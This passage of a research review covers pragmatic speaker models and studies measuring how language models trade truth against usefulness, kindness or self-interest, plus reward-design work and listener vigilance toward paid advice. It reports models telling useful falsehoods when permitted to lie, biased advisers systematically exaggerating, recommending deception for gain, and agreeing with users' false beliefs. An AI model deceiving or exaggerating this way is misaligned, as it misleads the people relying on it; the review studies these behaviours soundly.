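The evidence that reasoning raised λ was overwhelming for GPT-3.5 Turbo, both versions of Llama 2, and Mixtral Instruct. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more helpful, often at the cost of honesty. The table supports this mainly for Mixtral Instruct, whose share of true messages fell by 34 points. Llama 2 became more truthful with reasoning even though its λ rose, because its messages had been close to useless before.

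Some of the apparent lies look like mistakes. In one trial, green was worth −1 and spots were worth +2, so a green spotted mushroom was worth +1 and was the best in the patch. Mixtral Instruct worked this out in its reasoning, then gave the message "Green is worth +1". That is false but useful, so it counts towards a high λ. But "Spotted is worth +2" was true and would have helped the tourist more, so it was the better choice at any value of λ. Mixtral Instruct more likely confused the value of the mushroom with the value of its colour.

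In the free-choice task, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo avoided the conflict between truth and usefulness by finding messages that were true and usually helpful too. They couldn't do this in the other task, where a model had to say a given message or stay silent. The table gives λ for models that wrote out their reasoning, alongside Linglib's figures for people.

| Speaker | Honesty instructions | Neutral instructions | Helpfulness instructions |
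|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Mixtral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With neutral instructions, GPT-4 Turbo mostly refused to say useful falsehoods, and 94% of the messages it agreed to say were true. With helpfulness instructions, 44% were true, and the model weighted truth against usefulness as people did with neutral instructions. The helpfulness instructions also told the model, "You are allowed to lie." GPT-4 Turbo needed this permission to say useful falsehoods, whereas people said them without it.

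When instructed to be honest, GPT-4 Turbo should have agreed to say every true message, useful or not. It agreed to only 21% of the messages, although about 30% were true, judging by what was said by the models that agreed to everything. It mostly avoided falsehoods, but still left out true messages that wouldn't help.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the mushrooms with houses and restaurant dishes. GPT-4 Turbo still reached a λ of 0.75 when it had permission to lie, while GPT-4 dropped from 0.70 to about 0.15. A weight measured with one cover story therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another, even when the arithmetic is identical.

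### Later systems

The closest successor to this method replaces usefulness with kindness. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted an RSA model of polite speech to language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In a typical scenario, someone asks how their cake tasted, and the speaker would give it one star out of five. The speaker chooses from eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The RSA model weights three aims separately: conveying the true opinion, making the listener feel good, and appearing to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness.

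People who want to be both informative and kind tend to use indirect phrases such as "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues found that language model versions that reason before answering put more weight on information and less on the listener's feelings. Instructions to be informative or kind moved the models in the expected direction, but further than they moved people. Murthy and colleagues also tracked smaller open models through training on human preferences. The weights on information and feelings changed most in the first quarter of that training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method.

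The reasoning result may be compatible with the 2024 one, though they seem to conflict, because one study sets truth against usefulness and the other sets it against kindness. Making someone feel good about a cake doesn't help them choose a better one, so a model could put more weight on both truth and usefulness and less on kindness.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave language models dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with personal gain. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Gemini 3 Flash and models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families recommended honesty more often when they reasoned first, and generally even more often when they reasoned for longer.

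Their arguments don't fully explain the change. When another model was given the reasoning up to just before the decision, it could predict nearly all the honest recommendations but did no better than chance on the deceptive ones. Yuan and colleagues also found that rewording the dilemma or sampling a new answer overturned deceptive recommendations much more often than honest ones. They infer that honesty is the more stable state, and that reasoning gives a model more opportunities to settle into it. But lying to keep a raise is very different from lying to save a tourist from a bad mushroom, so we can't infer λ for the same systems from these results.

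Longer conversations can produce much less honesty than the mushroom tasks did. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, describes AI-LieDar, which studied language models in situations where truth and utility conflict. The models were truthful less than half the time, and their truthfulness still varied when the researchers explicitly asked them to be truthful or to deceive.

All the speakers in the 2023 model want what is good for the listener, but an adviser may have other interests. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and Amiri-Margavi, 2026) tested language models in a game from economics, in which an adviser knows the true state and wants the listener to choose something higher than is best for the listener. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's theory of the game predicts that the adviser will reveal only a rough range, because the listener would distrust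 anything more precise. The language models revealed nearly everything, but exaggerated by a constant amount that was larger when their bias was larger. Telling them to maximise their payoff rather than be honest made almost no difference, whereas permission to lie had changed GPT-4 Turbo's answers. A listener who took these advisers literally would always choose too high, but one who knew the size of the exaggeration could subtract it and recover nearly the whole truth.

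## How can a machine infer what people want from what they say?

Someone who wants a cleaning robot to charge in the living room might praise it for doing so, tell it to go there next time, or complain about finding it in the kitchen. All three remarks express the same preference, but only the second resembles a command. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) tried to build a machine that could learn from all three kinds. This work came before the 2021 speaker model and includes no theory of why people choose the words they do.

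Their learner scores how positive each message is and lists the features it concerns. Praise concerns whatever the learner has just done, a suggestion concerns the action it names, and a description such as "I think Yellow is bad" concerns the feature itself. The learner then uses linear regression to find the feature values that best explain the scores.

To collect feedback, Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one player steered a robot that picked up coloured shapes, and the other, who could see what the shapes were worth, sent messages after each round. They then paired 148 new people with artificial learners. A learner that took messages literally averaged 34.7% of the maximum score, and a neural network trained on the human games averaged 35.0%. Adding two rules to the literal learner raised its score to 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who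 had the advantage of seeing their score.

Under one rule, the learner treats a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as praise. Under the other, it marks down every feature the teacher leaves out, on the assumption that people mention what matters. This second rule works when teachers point out good things, as they usually did. But the learner also applies it after "I think Yellow is bad", and so marks down pink and blue without evidence. A listener who considered why the teacher had said this wouldn't make that mistake. Sumers and colleagues suggested adding such reasoning, which requires a model of the speaker.

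### Reward functions as evidence

Two papers from 2022 combine the 2021 speaker with an idea from Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist who co-wrote both. Engineers often tell a machine what to do by writing a **reward function**, a formula that scores what happens. The best formula to give a machine isn't always the one that expresses what its designer cares about. Singh, Lewis and Barto showed this with a simulated animal in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They judged the animal only by how long it went without hunger, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, the best also penalised thirst. Choosing a reward function for the behaviour it will produce is called **reward design**.

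**Inverse reward design** works backwards from the formula to what the designer wanted. In an example from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt, and it later encounters lava, which her formula doesn't penalise. A robot that takes the formula literally may drive straight in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the formula as evidence:

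P(formula | true reward, test maps) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour that the formula produces on the test maps)

Bayes' rule then gives the probable true rewards. Alice's maps had no lava, so her formula would have worked equally well on them whether she feared lava or loved it. The formula therefore gives no evidence of how she feels about lava. A cautious robot can then plan for the worst plausible case and go round the lava. It would also go round an unexpected pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

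They compare this to inferring "not all" from "some". Alice acts as an RSA speaker, and the robot as a pragmatic listener.

### Utterances as reward functions

In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) replace Alice's formula with an utterance. An utterance such as "Blue is −2" changes what a listener does, just as a reward function changes what a robot does, and a helpful speaker chooses it for that effect. Most people can't write a good reward function, but they can talk, including about things that aren't present, such as poisonous mushrooms when none are in sight.

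Alice knows which maps she is designing for. A speaker sees the context in front of the listener but not the ones the listener will face later. The speaker's utility therefore has two parts, weighted by the horizon *H*, the number of choices the listener will make after hearing the utterance:

U = (1/*H*) × present reward + (1 − 1/*H*) × future reward

Present reward is the quantity that the 2021 expected-reward speaker maximises in the visible context. Future reward is the average of that quantity over all possible contexts. This formulation comes from *How to talk so AI will learn*, the second of the 2022 papers. The first paper didn't divide by the horizon, *H*, so its speakers became more decisive as the horizon grew.

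Speakers can now give instructions as well as descriptions. A literal listener who hears "take the red spotted mushroom" takes one if it's there and otherwise picks at random. With the usual mushroom values and three mushrooms to a patch, the named mushroom appears in a third of patches, so a listener told to take a mushroom worth *v* earns an average of only *v*/4 on future patches. Even a listener told to "take the green spotted mushroom", the most valuable of the nine, averages 0.75, compared with 1.28 for one told "green is +2".

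Here is how four messages score when the visible patch has a red spotted mushroom (+1), a red solid one (0) and a blue striped one (−3):

| Message | Present reward | Future reward | Utility at *H* = 1 | *H* = 2 | *H* = 4 | *H* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the red spotted mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Spots are +2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
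| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 |

The instruction is the best message when the horizon *H* is 1. As *H* increases, the best message becomes an exaggeration about spots, then a warning about blue, and finally a fact about green, which is useless in this patch but the most useful fact in general. In the first paper's simulations, near-optimal speakers gave only descriptions once *H* exceeded 2.

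That threshold depends on how many options the listener has. With three mushrooms, a description can often single out the best one, so instructions have only a small advantage even at *H* = 1. Sumers and colleagues found that instructions become more attractive in larger patches, because a description often fails to single out one mushroom, while an instruction always can.

### How far ahead is the speaker looking?

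A pragmatic listener reverses this reasoning to infer the feature values, but needs to know the horizon. Suppose a patch has only blue mushrooms, and the guide says "take the blue spotted one". If the guide is thinking only of this patch, the listener can infer that spots are probably better than the alternatives, but learns nothing about blue, since every option is blue.

A listener who assumes that the guide is thinking of many future patches will instead reason that the guide would name this mushroom only if it were worth taking in general. The listener concludes that blue is probably good as well, but blue is the worst colour. Assuming too long a horizon makes the listener overgeneralise in this way, and in simulations by Sumers and colleagues it could leave a pragmatic listener worse off than a literal one.

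Their solution is to infer the horizon and the feature values together:

P(values | utterance, context) ∝ Σ P(utterance | values, context, *H*) × P(*H*) × P(values), summed over *H*

The listener starts with six possible horizons, ranging from 1 to 10 and all equally likely, and uses the type of message to help narrow them down. Speakers with short horizons favour instructions, so an instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking mainly of this patch, and the listener generalises cautiously. A description suggests a longer horizon, so the listener can draw broader conclusions.

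### Advice from 99 mushroom guides

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues tested this on people. They recruited 119 participants as guides to advise tourists and kept 99 after comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, producing 2,772 utterances in total. Guides could see one patch on each tourist's route and knew whether the tourist would go on to zero, one or three unseen patches (horizons of 1, 2 and 4). For each tourist, they chose one utterance from a set of nine instructions and 16 descriptions.

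Most guides used both kinds of message. As the model predicts, they favoured instructions at *H* = 1 and descriptions at the longer horizons. The researchers then gave every utterance to several simulated listeners and measured how well each listener would do across all patches. Perfect choices would earn 1.75.

They also measured **regret**, the reward a learner misses by not always making the best choice. Taking a mushroom worth 1 when one worth 3 is available adds 2 to the learner's regret. Each simulated learner began with what it had inferred from the utterance, then made 25 choices and learned from the results.

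| Listener | Future reward | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No language | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes *H* = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes *H* = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows *H* | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers *H* | 0.94 | 9.55 |

A single utterance therefore reduced regret by about a fifth. The size of the benefit depends on how hard it is to learn alone, which Sumers and colleagues made fairly easy by keeping noise in the rewards low. Most of the reduction came from interpreting the utterance literally, which lowered regret by 1.91 compared with a learner without language. Inferring the horizon lowered it by another 0.68.

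Surprisingly, inferring the horizon led to slightly more future reward (a difference of only 0.01) than knowing it, which suggests that guides didn't plan for exactly the horizon they were given. A listener who infers the horizon can allow for a guide who looks one patch ahead when the tourist is visiting four. Assuming *H* = 4 also did better than assuming *H* = 1, so overgeneralising was the less harmful error here, probably because about two-thirds of the utterances came from guides with longer horizons.

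### Guides who wouldn't exaggerate

The averages combine instructions and descriptions, on which pragmatic reasoning had opposite effects. Sumers and colleagues found that the listener who infers the horizon earned 0.42 more future reward than the literal listener from the 1,203 instructions, but 0.07 less from the 1,569 descriptions. By these figures, a listener who reasoned pragmatically about instructions but took descriptions literally would have earned about 0.97, more than any listener they tested.

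The loss seems to occur because the pragmatic listener assumes that guides exaggerate as the 2021 speaker does, and so discounts the values they state. But the guides almost always gave true values, even when an exaggeration would have earned the tourist more.

The attention checks may have encouraged this a little. In eight trials, guides had to give the value of a chosen feature, and the researchers excluded anyone who gave fewer than seven true answers. But the true answer in those trials also led the tourist to a good mushroom, so the checks wouldn't have removed people who exaggerate to be helpful.

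Sumers and colleagues conclude that their objective is "too weak". If the listener could count on speakers to be truthful as well as useful, each description would rule out more possibilities. They propose adding a goal of informing the listener, and the 2023 article gives truthfulness its own weight, which neither 2022 paper includes.

### Speakers with something to gain

A listener built on the 2022 model would also be easy to exploit, because it assumes that the speaker wants what is best for it. Oktar and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2024. Their speaker maximises a mixture of two rewards:

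Joint reward = *b* × listener's reward + (1 − *b*) × speaker's reward

Here *b* is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (altruistic). The papers call it λ, but it is not the weight λ in the 2023 model. A vigilant listener uses beliefs about *b* and the speaker's reward to judge how informative a recommendation is.

In a simplified case, you are offered two credit cards, each equally likely to be good for you (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and you will take whichever one an acquaintance recommends. The acquaintance knows which are good, cares equally about your reward and their own (*b* = 0.5), and chooses by soft-max with β = 10. If they recommend the first card and gain nothing by it, the probability that it is good rises from 50% to 75%. If they get a bonus worth 1 for recommending it, the probability rises only to 57%, because the bonus gives them a reason to recommend it even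 if it is bad. With a more benevolent friend (*b* = 0.9), the bonus lowers the probability only from 75% to 70%.

Oktar and colleagues tested these predictions on 77 people, who imagined a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommending a credit card. The recommender received a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants trusted the advice more when they considered the recommender altruistic and less when the bonus was larger, and the bonus reduced their trust less when they considered the recommender altruistic. This last effect, the model's main prediction, was only just statistically significant.

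The evidence is stronger in a fuller 2025 version, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, which added scenarios about houses and medicines. In its first experiment, with 626 people, the model's predictions correlated with average ratings at between 0.94 and 0.99, but a much simpler rule, benevolence minus incentive, fitted the ratings slightly better overall.

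The second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished the model from the simple rule by giving adviser and listener a shared interest, such as an equal split of the referral bonus. A larger bonus should then make the advice more attractive, and participants did rate it more highly. In all three scenarios, the model's predictions had a 0.96 correlation with average ratings, while the simple rule's correlation was negative.

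This rules out the idea that people automatically distrust anyone who is paid. It doesn't show that they carry out the Bayesian calculation, because someone could get similar results by first checking whether the paid person's bonus helps them too, then adding or subtracting it. The researchers also explained the shared interest to participants beforehand and excluded 83 who still didn't understand it, so the experiment is weaker evidence of whether people notice shared interests unprompted.

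### Do language models discount a sales pitch?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave the same scenarios to ten language models that newer systems have since replaced. In separate conversations, each one rated the advisers' trustworthiness, the incentives and the recommended option. They then checked whether the ratings of the recommended option matched what the rational model predicts from the other two sets of ratings.

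| Language model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The larger models that answered without extended reasoning did best. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did reasonably well when it received the advice itself, correlating at 0.79 with the rational model. The correlation fell to −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the advice, which is the position an assistant is usually in.

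Wu and colleagues then took 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B to rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. The ratings' correlations with the rational model fell below 0.2. Telling the language models to consider the channel's "intentions and incentives" raised the correlation in most cases, but the highest was still only 0.31. The ratings generally fitted the rational model better for short transcripts than for long ones, which suggests that other details interfered with the language models' judgments.

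A low correlation here means that the models' ratings of the product didn't vary with trust and incentives as the rational model predicts. It doesn't show that the models believed the adverts. Every channel in the sample had a sponsor, so the incentives probably differed less than bonuses of $0 and $1,000 do, which would lower the correlation even for a sceptical reader. The models may also have been judging how well the presenter knew the product, which the rational model doesn't include.

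Users can have motives too. Wu and colleagues suggest that a language model lacks vigilance when it follows a malicious user's instructions or agrees with a user's false belief, and *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) interprets these failures the same way.

Listeners who are wary of a speaker's motives may still be misled if the speaker anticipates their reasoning. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites work by Fang and colleagues which found that listeners don't guard against speakers who exploit their pragmatic inferences. For example, a child who has eaten every cookie could say they ate "some", knowing that the parent will conclude they didn't eat them all.
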